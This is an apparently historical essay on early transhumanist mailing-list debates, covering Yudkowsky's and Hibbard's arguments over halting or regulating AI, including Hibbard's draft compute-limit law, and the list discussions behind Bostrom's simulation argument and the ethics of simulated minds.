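By April 2001 Leitl was asking only that researchers "hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky replied that nobody could eliminate existential risks (those of human extinction or permanent ruin), so people should try to minimize the total risk. He was arguing mainly against Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had urged humanity a year earlier in Wired magazine to give up the most dangerous technologies.

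Yudkowsky imagined that relinquishment had a 1% chance of removing the risk completely. In the other 99% of cases it would fail, and "rogue factions" working in secret would leave a 60% risk. The total is

0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%,

compared with 20% for going ahead. Joy's policy looks better only to someone who regards a 60% risk and a 20% risk as equally disastrous, because it at least offers a 1% chance of escape. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave relinquishment a 5% chance of success and a 90% risk if it failed, which comes to 85.5%.

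The arithmetic is right, but he made up the numbers. Let b be the risk of going ahead, r the risk after a failed attempt to stop, and p the chance that the attempt succeeds and removes the risk. Trying to stop is safer if (1 − p)r < b, or

p > 1 − b/r.

By Yudkowsky's figures, going ahead carries a 20% risk and a failed attempt raises it to 60%, so an attempt needs a two in three chance of success to be worthwhile. If failure raised the risk only to 25%, a one in five chance would be enough. The argument therefore depends on his reasons for expecting failure to be so much worse than going ahead.

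One reason was that Yudkowsky wanted AI to come before nanotechnology. Suppose that each carries a 20% risk. The total risk is 36% if nanotechnology comes first, because humanity has to survive both, but only 20% if Friendly AI comes first and makes nanotechnology safe.

He also expected careful developers to win if AI came soon. He thought that building an AI would take less intelligence as computers improved, so the most able researchers would succeed first, and that they were the most likely to understand Friendliness. But faster computers would not make Friendliness any easier. With enough computing power, people who could never make an AI safe would be able to build one. At that point, he thought humanity might survive competition among ten first-rank projects, "but not a hundred".

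Finally, he assumed that a ban would stop AI research in law-abiding countries but would not stop computers from improving. As they did, AI would come within reach of nations that ignored the ban, then of factions, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". He proposed instead to choose the technology he liked and try to accelerate it, which would do some good even without political power.

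Leitl wanted a delay, not a permanent ban. When another member asked what "ready" meant, Leitl said that people needed to become less vulnerable, and that uploading would take longer to develop than AI because it requires imitating the brain in great detail. Given enough time, he thought, uploads might keep up with the machines. He feared that an evolved program would suddenly exploit all the computing power that clumsy human-written software was wasting. Sandberg asked why software should improve in a single jump. Yudkowsky's calculation did not include a delay that reduced the risk without removing it.

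Two of his reasons look weaker in 2026. The nanotechnology he feared has not arrived, and the strongest AI systems come from companies with enormous data centers, not from basements. It is harder to say whether the most able developers are also careful enough.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

*Creating Friendly AI* also argued against regulation. Yudkowsky expected Congress to prefer rules that sounded strict, such as unbreakable laws of robotics, and thought no court could check whether programmers had understood Friendliness. He compared such regulation to a law requiring modular code, which would lead programmers who didn't grasp the idea to write code that only looked modular. He thought a review board could help if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, but that its interference with the other projects might do more harm.

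Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the Singularity Institute's neglect of politics "a fundamental error". He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, and that the owners, rather than the researchers, would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would use them to pursue profit, and governments to pursue political and military power. He thought only a public movement and a regulatory agency could make such owners protect everyone else.

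Yudkowsky replied on 10 May 2003 that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the real danger was accidents. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI values could give it fair ones, and that anyone who didn't know how was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He admitted that he might treat the matter as ordinary politics if AI's effects were gradual enough for officials to understand. Hibbard pointed out that Americans already relied on officials to judge the safety of nuclear power plants.

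Hibbard's argument doesn't require anyone to be malicious. As Hibbard wrote later that month, even well-meaning institutions might compromise safety for mildly selfish motives, and that is a common way for accidents to happen. Ben Goertzel thought the two sides really disagreed about speed, since regulation and peer review could help only if AI advanced gradually. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He saw three options:

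1. Governments could prohibit AI, as Joy wanted. Hibbard thought this technically impossible and politically unlikely, because people would want the benefits.
2. They could allow it without regulation, which he took to be the view of the institute and most SL4 members. He thought the public would not stand for this once machines became frighteningly intelligent, and that the result would almost certainly be unsafe.
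3. They could allow it and regulate it, which he called the best of "a set of bad alternatives".

One objection was that rules would hold back only the projects that obeyed them. He answered that illegal projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while the government could fund something like the Manhattan Project. He found it "a disturbing problem" that some countries might not regulate AI at all, and could only hope that democracies would be richer and reach a safe Singularity first.

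### The draft law

Yudkowsky responded by asking for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said every previous advocate of regulation had failed to provide one. On 29 May, Hibbard posted a draft requiring any machine that learned and could perform at least 10¹⁵ operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial value, as in his 2001 plan. People could apply for exemptions for harmless learning programs.

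Hibbard gave more space to enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit. Powerful chips would detect when someone had linked too many of them and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Police would cultivate informers, since outlaw designers would quarrel and turn each other in. Treaties would ban military use and set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. In a milder version, private projects could get licenses if they accepted inspectors on their design teams. Hibbard also listed "wild cards" that could defeat the plan, including an AI that needed far less computing power than expected and Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2s.

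Yudkowsky answered with his objection about tiny mannequins. If Congress had passed the draft, every large AI project would have had to use a design that its author revised the next year, much as *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted. But the draft's enforcement plan doesn't depend on the happiness goal, and current proposals resemble that plan. *Keep the Future Human* recommends an agreement between the United States, China and other countries, with verified limits on the computing power used to train and run AI.

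Computing limits have problems of their own. Hibbard's limit was about 25 times the speed of the Japanese supercomputer he gave as an example of a likely site for the first intelligent machine. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, is about as fast as that limit. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that applied only to AI models above a threshold of training operations. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) recounts his warning that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, a concern close to one of Hibbard's wild cards.

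### The charge of contempt for democracy

Hibbard accused the institute of "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public", and quoted shortened versions of two messages as evidence. In the first, Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, so "the masses" did not deserve Hibbard's faith. In the second, Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy." He thought that Congress could not understand how little it knew, and that politicians with a popular mandate lacked the humility to survive the Singularity.

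The first message shows contempt for the public, but Samantha Atkins signed it with only her first name, while Yudkowsky signed his message as a research fellow of the institute. Atkins had also been less dismissive in October 2000, when she argued that society would see AI coming and could learn to trust it. She warned then against building a superintelligence in a basement and "springing it on the world".

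Yudkowsky's message is about the competence of politicians, not the worth of ordinary people, so the charge of contempt for the public is unfair. He wanted an AI that represented the whole species, and had written in 2001 that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" rarely works as a social process. But he did want to bypass the democratic process, and his plan gave the public no say in whether anyone should build the AI or who should do it. Hibbard (2006) raised this difficulty in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asking whether the institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone but a government could enforce a friendly design.

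### Yudkowsky calls for a halt

Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether slower progress was desirable before he changed his mind about government. In June 2013, he argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI* that slower growth was probably good news. He reasoned that friendly AI required a long series of insights, each building on the last, while many people working in parallel with a lot of computing power could produce unfriendly AI. He wished unfriendly AI would arrive in 2055 instead of 2035. He had already argued in 2001 that faster computers helped careless people more than careful ones, but at that time he was also worried about nanotechnology and did not want computing to slow down. One commenter objected that the 2013 argument depended on so many separate claims that the chance of all of them being true was below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone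 can make an event look improbable by listing enough supposed requirements and ignoring other routes to it.

Yudkowsky was still not proposing a ban. A year earlier, his institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, had agreed with Goertzel that humans were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). But in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky replied in Time magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He thought that making superhuman AI safe might take thirty years or more, and that a first failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

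The formula behind Yudkowsky's 2001 argument is consistent with this reversal. If going ahead carries a 95% risk and a failed halt a 99% risk, a halt needs only about a 4% chance of success to be worth trying. Yudkowsky was as willing to compare risks as before, but he had come to believe that going ahead would almost certainly kill everyone.

In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, whom he knew from the Extropians list. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), which sides with the supporters of AI, he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centers in countries that broke it. He would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war. In 2000 he had asked Leitl how he could be so sure he knew better than the people building AI, and that question now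 applies to Yudkowsky himself. One difference is that a treaty would give countries public warning and leave the decision to governments.

The others stressed the danger of not building advanced AI. More argued that everyone is already dying of aging and that AI could help prevent it. About 60 million of the world's more than 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI would immediately end all death, delaying it by a year would save more people now alive than would die during the delay, provided it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. More's argument is therefore strong against a delay that doesn't reduce the risk, but weak if Yudkowsky is even roughly right about how large the risk is. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to the perfect one Yudkowsky demanded. Layers work well if people can repair them after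 a failure, but Yudkowsky denies that they would get the chance.

Hibbard's position changed less. In 2005 he complained that the institute's newer theory still neglected politics. Hibbard's *The Reductionist Apocalypse* lists a 2023 article, rejected by The New York Times and The Guardian, that called for transparency about AI on the internet. In the next AI item, from June 2025, he notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also advocating transparency.

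### Whether the lists delayed AI governance

At least one legislator took an early interest in AI. In April 2003, a month before Hibbard's critique, Representative Brad Sherman asked witnesses at a House Science Committee hearing on nanotechnology when AI would surpass human intelligence. Their answers ranged from 25 to 45 years. Hibbard observed that SL4 members discussing testimony before the committee had treated regulation as interference with their research. Sherman (2007), in *Engineered Intelligence*, warned that people might be creating a successor species, and Sherman (2019) gave the committee much the same statement. An organized group with detailed proposals might have given him something more specific to say. In November 2010, *What I would like the SIAI to publish* was still asking the institute for an analysis of the risks and benefits of slowing AI research.

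But a few hundred people on email lists had little power to change the law. Joy's article reached far more readers but did not lead to a ban, and Sherman, who sat in Congress, did not get one either. Hibbard himself thought that regulating AI in 2003 would be "counter-productive", because nobody had built anything close to real intelligence.

The lists' neglect of government therefore probably delayed research on regulation more than regulation itself. In 2003, researchers could have studied how inspectors might track chips or check a computing center without having an intelligent machine. Hibbard sketched answers to both questions in a single email, in which he admitted having no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

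## The simulation argument, from a leaked draft to a journal

Most of the futures that list members imagined contained enormous amounts of computing power. In 2001 Nick Bostrom, by then a lecturer at Yale, argued that later generations might use it to run ancestor-simulations, which would model past people in enough detail to make them conscious. If they ran many, most people with lives like ours would be living inside computers, and each of us would have to ask whether we were among them. Members of the Extropians list had been debating the argument since March 2001 when Bostrom (2003) presented it to philosophers in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, published in Philosophical Quarterly.

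### Earlier talk of simulated worlds

Moravec compared the numbers of simulated and original people before Bostrom did. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he described machine minds spreading through space and growing more powerful. He argued that if they spent even a tiny part of their effort on the human past, they would replay our history many times, and that the present moment is almost certainly one of the replays. The Extropians' magazine, *Extropy*, printed the essay in March 1993.

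In February 1996 Lee Corbin asked the list's members how they would act if someone from outside convinced them that their whole lives were virtual reality and that nobody around them really suffered. Corbin expected to stop caring about the poor and the sick, and to tell an old friend who wanted to visit that he was busy. He would stay polite at work, because he would still starve in the simulation if he lost his job. The list's public archive doesn't go back that far, but Finney kept a copy of the message and reposted it five years later.

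The subject returned in September 1999, when Spike Jones passed on a question from friends about how we know we are not uploads running on some unimaginably advanced computer. Darin Sunley remembered an earlier discussion on the list and suggested building gigantic particle accelerators to look for places where the universe's physics breaks down. The next day, Yudkowsky (1999) pointed out in *Is this world a computer simulation?* that a simulation might include quarks only inside particle accelerators, where people look for them.

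Half an hour later Yudkowsky came close to Bostrom's argument. He reasoned that tiny computers could hold far more minds than planets, so even if only one superintelligence in a million simulated civilizations like ours, the simulated ones would vastly outnumber the real ones. He still believed, on intuition, that this universe was real. Bradbury asked how he could be confident of that if there were simulated nanobots in his brain.

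Yudkowsky had the numbers but trusted his intuition instead. Bostrom showed what else people must accept if they do that. People who are confident that they are not simulated must believe that simulated people are rare, which means that either hardly any civilization ever becomes able to run such simulations or hardly any of those that can will want to.

### The three alternatives

Bostrom calls a civilization posthuman once it has most of the technology that physical laws and available resources allow. He concludes that at least one of three things is true:

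1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

He assumes substrate independence instead of arguing for it, and the rest is mostly arithmetic. Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilization runs. For every original history there are then, on average, f_P × f_I × N simulated ones. If original and simulated histories contain the same number of people on average, the fraction of people who are simulated is

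f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1).

Suppose that one civilization in ten survives, one in a hundred of the survivors is interested, and each interested civilization runs a million simulations. Out of 1,000 civilizations, 100 survive and one of them runs simulations. That makes 1,000 original histories and a million simulated ones, so 99.9% of people are simulated. Other made-up values show how small the first two fractions have to be to change the result:

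| Civilizations that survive | Survivors that are interested | Simulations each one runs | People who are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 1 million | 1% |

A million simulations is a modest number by Bostrom's estimates. He assumed that about 100 billion people had lived for 50 years each, and that simulating a brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Simulators would need to compute only enough of the universe to keep the people inside from noticing anything odd. He also assumed that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. That figure came from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury, the list member who had teased Yudkowsky about nanobots.

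Bostrom underestimated the operations needed to simulate all of human history in both 2001 and 2003. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) counted three million seconds in a year. In 2003 he corrected this to 30 million and raised the total tenfold, to between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, but his figures multiply to about 15 times that. The error doesn't affect the argument, because Bradbury's planet-sized computer could still simulate all of human history a million times in about 15 seconds.

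In the argument's last step, Bostrom holds that if 99.9% of people like you are simulated, and you have no evidence about whether you are one of them, you should be 99.9% sure that you are. He never claimed that the third alternative was true. In December 2001 he told the list that he put the probability of living in a simulation below 30%, and in the 2003 article he recommended dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number.

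### Hanson's advice for simulated people

The list learned of the draft through Robin Hanson, who announced his essay *How To Live In A Simulation* on the morning of 13 March 2001. *How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001) credits a paper by Bostrom, then circulating privately, as its immediate inspiration. Bostrom was partly responsible for the leak himself, since he stated his three alternatives on the list that evening and posted the draft's web address two days later. The web version of the journal article dates the first version to May 2001, which is two months too late.

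Hanson asked what people should do if they might be simulated. He guessed at the simulators' motives from the reasons people make simulations today, and thought many simulators would want entertainment. Someone in the future might order a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium and attend as a guest. The simulation might last one night and contain only the people in the building. If the guest left for the city, the program might erase the partygoers and create people for the next street.

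A simulated partygoer who wanted to go on living should therefore keep the guest from leaving or getting bored, and has little reason to save for retirement. Nobody knows that they are at such a party, but based on what he thought the possible simulations favored on average, Hanson advised people to live more for today, care less about others, be entertaining, take part in important events, and keep any famous people nearby happy, since future visitors would probably choose to play the famous.

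Finney counted 21 ifs in the essay and thought an equally plausible story could reverse almost every piece of its advice. Hanson had suggested making the world look likely to become rich, so that it would resemble the simulators' own past. Finney answered that the simulators might be exploring alternative histories and would find a familiar one boring. Hanson replied that the same complaint applied to most discussions of the future, and that people should do the best they can.

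Finney was right about most of the advice. Hanson's method works only if the possible motives don't cancel out, and he had no evidence about how common each motive would be. Bostrom's later view is close to Finney's. In the 2025 FAQ, he calls Hanson's considerations weak and partly outweighed by others, and recommends that we behave in much the same way whether or not we are simulated.

### Why anyone would run one, and who might forbid it

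On 1 December 2001, Bostrom announced the finished paper to the Extropians and mentioned that members had already discussed a "leaked" version (*New website*). The same day, he told the everything-list that the paper had existed in "half-baked form" for much too long (*The Simulation Argument*). This time members concentrated on the second alternative.

Samantha Atkins could not see why posthumans would want to simulate their ancestors. Atkins compared it to keeping an overcomplicated snow globe on a desk and called it "pointless and even cruel" to the people inside. Atkins thought posthumans were more likely to bring some of the dead into the future and let them lead new lives. Bostrom answered with a list of motives: curiosity, art, nostalgia, the wish to play a historical figure, research into how history might have gone, and a home for uploaded people. Corbin had already given an example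 in March, in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list. Corbin pretended to live in a world where Germany had won the Second World War and historians simulated worlds like ours to find out what would have happened if it had lost.

Atkins's objection may well be true of most posthumans, but the second alternative holds only if it is true of nearly all of them. In the first row of the table, 99% of posthuman civilizations have no interest in ancestor-simulations, but almost everybody is still simulated.

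A government could stop the few who were interested in running simulations. Yudkowsky had written in March that our civilization was heading for either extermination or Friendliness, and that neither future would allow anyone to simulate whole civilizations without regard for the people in them. Bostrom agreed that something like this might happen to our civilization. He gave three reasons to expect a singleton, a single stable power in charge of everything. People might need one to prevent a disaster with self-replicating machines, or to stop rival colonizers from using up the resources of space in a race to claim them. Or a singularity might give one power a large enough lead to take control.

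The difficulty was that nearly every posthuman civilization would have to become a singleton that banned ancestor-simulations. Bostrom called this a strong assumption but a real possibility, and the one to hope for. He doubted that moral disapproval alone would be enough. In the paper, he points out that people generally consider the human race's existence good despite the great suffering it involves, so advanced civilizations might not agree that creating another one is wrong. Even if they did, they would need the power to enforce the ban on every wealthy individual.

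### If simulations end early

Finney found some comfort in the idea of being simulated. If humans or their descendants run the simulation, human history must last long enough for such simulations to become common, which suggests that we have a long future. Hanson called this a good point, but Bostrom pointed out that simulations can be common even if very few civilizations survive, because each survivor may run a vast number. If one civilization in 10,000 survives and each survivor runs a billion simulations, there are 100,000 simulated histories for every original one, even though nearly all the original civilizations die out.

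The simulators might also stop each simulation just before its inhabitants became posthuman, because a posthuman civilization would take far more computing power to simulate than a human one. Bradbury thought they would let many simulations run on, perhaps to see how many ways a civilization can "crash and burn" when it reaches the singularity. Hanson granted this but answered that the relative numbers of short and long simulations matter. If the later part of a simulation took a thousand times as much computing power as the earlier part, a simulator could run about a thousand versions of our own period with the computing power needed for one that continued to the end. Most people in our position would then be in the short versions.

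Hanson had joked that the more we want our descendants to be rich, the more we should hope to be living in a simulation. Bostrom preferred the second alternative, in which humanity can have a long future but people don't run ancestor-simulations. The first means that we will almost certainly never become posthuman. The third means that we are living in a simulation, and someone may turn us off when we are about to become posthuman.

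Other members doubted that anyone could know enough about the simulators to draw such conclusions. Emlyn O'Regan objected that Bostrom was making assumptions about the physics of a universe nobody had seen. He added that simulators short of computing power could run the simulation more slowly without the people inside noticing. Bostrom replied that the resources needed were still a consideration, because we do not know that computing uses none in that universe, and that simulators might lose interest if our world slowed almost to a stop. Chris Hibbert, who had read the draft without its equations, found the argument plausible but saw no reason in it to do anything differently.

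### From the 2001 text to the 2003 text

In the abstract of his 2001 draft, Bostrom wrote that "the transhumanist dogma" that we may well become posthumans who run ancestor-simulations is false, unless we are living in a simulation. The phrase suited his first readers. When he summarized the draft for the Extropians in March 2001, he told them that their own "naive transhumanist dogma" was false. Few readers of Philosophical Quarterly held any such dogma, and in the version published there in 2003, Bostrom changed the phrase to "the belief".

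Bostrom also rewrote the paper's last sentence, which a list member, O'Regan, had misread. In the 2001 text, Bostrom wrote that one naive transhumanist dogma is false and then, after a colon, that you and your descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor-simulation unless you are in one now. O'Regan took the words after the colon to be the false dogma, which reversed the meaning. He proposed a clearer version, and Bostrom agreed with it. In the published version, Bostrom kept the conclusion but dropped the mention of a dogma, so readers could no longer confuse the two.

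Bostrom probably made another addition in response to an objection on the everything-list. The day after the announcement, a member complained that he had only restated the doomsday argument about how many humans there will ever be. Bostrom replied that his argument needed a much weaker assumption, because it compared only observers who could not tell their experiences apart. In 2003 he added a section defending the step from the fraction of people who are simulated to how strongly you should believe that you are one of them, with a paragraph for readers worried about the doomsday argument. Most simulated people would not have experiences identical to yours, so he went beyond his email and argued that the step also works for people with different experiences, provided that nothing in those experiences shows who is simulated.

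The new paragraph on "shadow-people" continues the discussion of Hanson's essay. Hanson had imagined crowds of crudely simulated people who mumble "peas and carrots" like extras in a film. Finney doubted that unconscious extras could fool real people who knew them well. In 2003 Bostrom questioned whether anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. He also calculated that, because an ancestor-simulation contains about 100 billion people, there would have to be about 100 billion times as many single-person simulations as ancestor-simulations before most simulated people lived in one. Anyone tempted by Hanson's advice to care less about others would need a reason to think single-person simulations are that common.

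Bostrom thanked Bradbury, Hanson, Finney and Yudkowsky, among others, in the published article. His account of the argument's origin in the 2025 FAQ doesn't mention the lists. He says he tried a rudimentary version on colleagues during conference coffee breaks for a couple of years, then worked out the exact form one evening while visiting the gym at Yale. The acknowledgments and the FAQ can both be true. The emails contain no earlier statement of the three alternatives by anyone else, which suggests that the list helped test the paper but didn't originate its argument.

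### Objections in print

The most common objection appeared on the list before Bostrom had finished the paper. In March 2001, Steve Nichols argued that Bostrom had left out a fourth possibility, that we are the original people whom later simulations will copy. The podcaster Joe Rogan raised much the same objection with Bostrom in 2019. Bostrom does not deny that we could be the originals, but if simulated people will greatly outnumber original ones and everyone guesses that they are an original, nearly everyone will be wrong.

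The philosopher Brian Weatherson accepted that most people like us may be simulated and rejected only the inference that we probably are. Bostrom replies in *The Simulation Argument*, his guide to the published debate, that Weatherson misread the principle behind that inference. He also notes that Weatherson concedes more than he does, since Bostrom himself sees no grounds for preferring the third alternative to the other two.

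Other critics said the argument undermines itself. It relies on what we know about physics and computers, but if we are simulated, we may know nothing about the physics of the world that contains the computer. Bostrom replies that if we are simulated, the third alternative is true, and if we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument holds. This is enough to show that one of the three alternatives is true, but it doesn't answer O'Regan's complaint about guessing at the simulators' budget.

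In 2011, Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki found a gap in the simulation argument. Its formula assumes that simulated histories contain, on average, about as many people as original ones. But civilizations that never run simulations might last a very long time. If that made the average original history a million times as populous as a simulated one, the simulated fraction of people in the example with 1,000 civilizations would fall from 99.9% to 0.1%. One way to repair the argument is to assume that the averages don't differ by nearly that much.

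Physicists have challenged the estimates of the resources a simulation would need. Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that simulating our universe is nearly impossible because of the energy it would take. Bostrom answers that this assumes a complete simulation, but simulators could fill in small or distant things only when someone looks, as Yudkowsky had suggested for quarks in 1999.

The philosopher Preston Greene argued in 2020 that we should neither run ancestor-simulations nor do experiments to find out whether we are in one, because either might lead the simulators to shut ours down. A later paper used this danger to argue for the second alternative, since every civilization would have the same reason to abstain. Bostrom replied, as he had on the list about singletons, that nearly all civilizations would have to abstain, because a few reckless exceptions could still account for most of the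 people like us.

### Digital minds after the argument

Earlier writers mostly treated digital minds as something future people would create or become. Bostrom gave philosophers a reason to consider whether they might already be digital minds, and whether such minds might be the most common kind. David Chalmers argued in *Reality+* (2022) that a simulated world would be real, so people who discovered they were living in one would not have to conclude that their lives were an illusion.

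The argument also gave people a selfish reason to treat simulated minds well. If no civilization can be sure that it is the original one, each has to consider that someone may be judging its behavior, including how it treats the people in its own simulations. Bostrom put this in a footnote in 2001 and moved it into the main text in 2003. In his 2024 paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, he extended the idea to superintelligence, suggesting that we should build one that would respect whatever norms simulators and other powerful beings may share. This reason depends on a guess that the simulators care about good conduct, so Finney's objection to guessing at their motives applies here too.

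Later researchers have also considered the harm people might do by running simulations themselves. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* describes how simulations could cause suffering on a catastrophic scale, for instance when people use them for research, for entertainment or to make threats. This danger exists whether or not we are simulated, provided the people in the simulations would be conscious.

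## What is owed to simulated people

Whoever ran an ancestor-simulation would have complete power over the people inside it, and could stop, erase or slow down their world without their noticing. In March 2001, members of the Extropians list debated what that person would owe the simulated people, in the same thread as Hanson's advice on how to live in a simulation. In 1998, they had discussed a harder case, in which the creator of a simulated world doesn't know whether anyone is in it.

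### A creator who can't find the inhabitants

The 1998 discussion, called "Ethics of being a Creator", grew out of a thread about atheism. One member had argued that an all-powerful god would be responsible for everything that happens. Anders Sandberg disagreed, using the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbors are on. These rules produce patterns that move, grow and even work as computers. Sandberg wrote that he could change any cell in a huge game but would struggle to predict how the game would turn out. He accepted responsibility for such a creation as a whole, but not for individual events in it.

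Henri Kluytmans replied that the least a creator could do was check for beings that could feel. The creator could save a copy of each one just before it died and restore it in a separate simulation, a kind of heaven, without disturbing the original world.

The next morning Sandberg pointed out three difficulties. Some beings decline gradually, like people with Alzheimer's disease, so the creator would have to decide which stage to save. The creator might not know which patterns were sentient. And someone would still have to prevent pain in the afterlife.

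He developed the second difficulty two days later. People are good at spotting things that move because they evolved in a world where this was essential. They are worse at spotting things that copy themselves, and in one simple system every pattern copies itself, so copying is useless there as a sign of life. Intelligence might be even harder to find. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, creatures exist only in the mathematical frequencies of a much larger pattern, and anyone who looked at that pattern piece by piece would miss them.

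Forecasting wouldn't help either. Sandberg was thinking of "class IV" systems, which mix order and disorder. Some of them, including the Game of Life, can carry out any computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so none can determine what an arbitrary world of this kind will eventually do. Sandberg concluded that the creator could do no better than run the world and watch.

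Predicting whether a simulated world will contain suffering is a separate problem from recognizing minds already in it. Turing's proof doesn't rule out a creator pausing a world and searching it for minds without knowing its future. The two problems are worse in combination, because if running a world is the only way to learn whether it will contain suffering, the test creates any beings who suffer in it.

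Even after finding the inhabitants, a creator would have to work out what was good for them. Sandberg imagined a creator who notices that human guts are full of bacteria and, meaning well, resurrects everyone without them. Kluytmans had suggested merging several saved copies into one "healthy" mind, but another member objected that the merged person would have contradictory memories, including one of lying helpless in front of a truck. Kluytmans admitted that "healthy" was a bad choice of word.

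Kluytmans also thought the creator could ask the beings whether they were happy. Sandberg doubted that the two sides would have enough in common to talk. He imagined the creator first trying serial messages and finding that the beings "just eat them."

Kluytmans's best idea was that the creator of a simulation could wait for a technological civilization to appear in it. Such a civilization changes its surroundings so much that the creator should notice, and could then replay the simulation and rescue the earlier generations. Sandberg thought this was on the right track, although the changes might be well hidden. But the method would miss any creature that suffers without building anything, and the replay would put everyone through their lives a second time.

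Sandberg, who called the subject "virgin ethical territory", believed that unpredictability limits a creator's responsibility. Someone who designs animals to a specification is responsible for them, he argued, but someone who chooses only a starting pattern and some rules can't know what will emerge. This is a good excuse for a creator who had no reason to expect minds to emerge, but not for one who knew they might and took the risk.

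In March 1999 another member, Glen Finney, posted *PHIL: Is it ethical to create special purpose sentients?* (Finney, 1999). He imagined a cardiologist who writes a program to give medical advice. Over the years the cardiologist adds general knowledge, medical ethics and an understanding of what the program is, until it can converse as well as a person. It still cares only about cardiology. When people no longer get sick, its owner switches it off, and it doesn't mind. Finney asked whether the program had deserved a share of its earnings, and whether anyone should build such a thing.

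### Whether simulated suffering is real

The makers of an ancestor-simulation would know where the people were, so in 2001 list members argued about whether those people mattered. On 15 March Robert Bradbury announced that he would convert a nearby brown dwarf, a failed star, into a land of "carnage, suffering and death (virtual of course)". He asked where the harm was, since none of it would be real. He added that the inhabitants might disagree, but that their opinions didn't count because they weren't real either. Bradbury liked to provoke, and he later described his part in the thread as hurling plague-infected dog meat over the wall.

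Bostrom answered within hours, "If you are injured, you know exactly where the harm is." He argued that a simulation consists of events in the "basement" universe, the physical world that contains the computer. When a simulated woman is in pain, circuits in that world are switching, just as neurons fire when a person with a biological brain is in pain. If she is conscious, her well-being matters as much as that person's.

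This answers the claim that a simulation is unreal, but it doesn't establish that the simulated woman feels anything. Searle could accept that the circuits are physical and still deny that she does.

Bradbury then compared simulated people to laboratory rats made for an experiment, and said that treating them as equals would condemn much research on real rats and mice. He also argued that society punishes people for committing murder but not for imagining it, and that a superintelligence's simulations are its imagination. But an ordinary imagined victim feels nothing, and Bostrom had already made an exception for thoughts detailed enough to bring a person into existence. Bradbury's last example was Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who can check his own mind for faults and may therefore be more self-aware than humans. Bradbury thought few people would hesitate to take Data apart. If he was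 right, that may show only that people are prejudiced against androids.

Hal Finney replied early on 16 March with a four-step argument that begins much like Moravec's surgery:

1. Replace every neuron in a person's brain with an electrical part that has the same effect on its neighbors. The person is still real, because it doesn't matter much whether neurons are made of protein or metal.
2. Replace those parts with a computer in the person's head that performs the same calculations. This only rearranges the circuits.
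3. Move the computer to a console somewhere else and let it control the body remotely. Moving a computer can't make anyone less real.
4. Replace the body with a simulated one. A person with a biological brain who used virtual reality would still be real, so this person is too.

At the end the person is entirely simulated, and Finney concluded that simulated people are as real as physical ones. Bostrom agreed and said he had the same reasons.

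The first step needs the most support because it assumes substrate independence, the view that experience does not depend on what a mind is made of. If experience fades as metal replaces protein, the later steps only rearrange a machine that behaves like a person without having a person's experience. The second step is also a bigger change than Finney suggested, since it replaces billions of physically interacting parts with one device that calculates what they would have done.

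Darin Sunley had considered a similar problem in June 1999. In a thought experiment then under discussion, someone scatters a brain's neurons across a continent and fires each one according to a script. Sunley objected that neurons in a working brain make one another fire, while scripted neurons do not, so the example proved nothing about whether a computer could be conscious. In Finney's computer, each calculated neuron does affect the next, unlike in a recording of a brain's activity.

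### Brent Allsop and the taste of salt

Brent Allsop rejected the first step, calling Finney's conclusion "basic extropian dogma" and saying it left out qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the saltiness of salt. His message survives in full in a reply by Emlyn O'Regan (2001), *Qualia trickery*.

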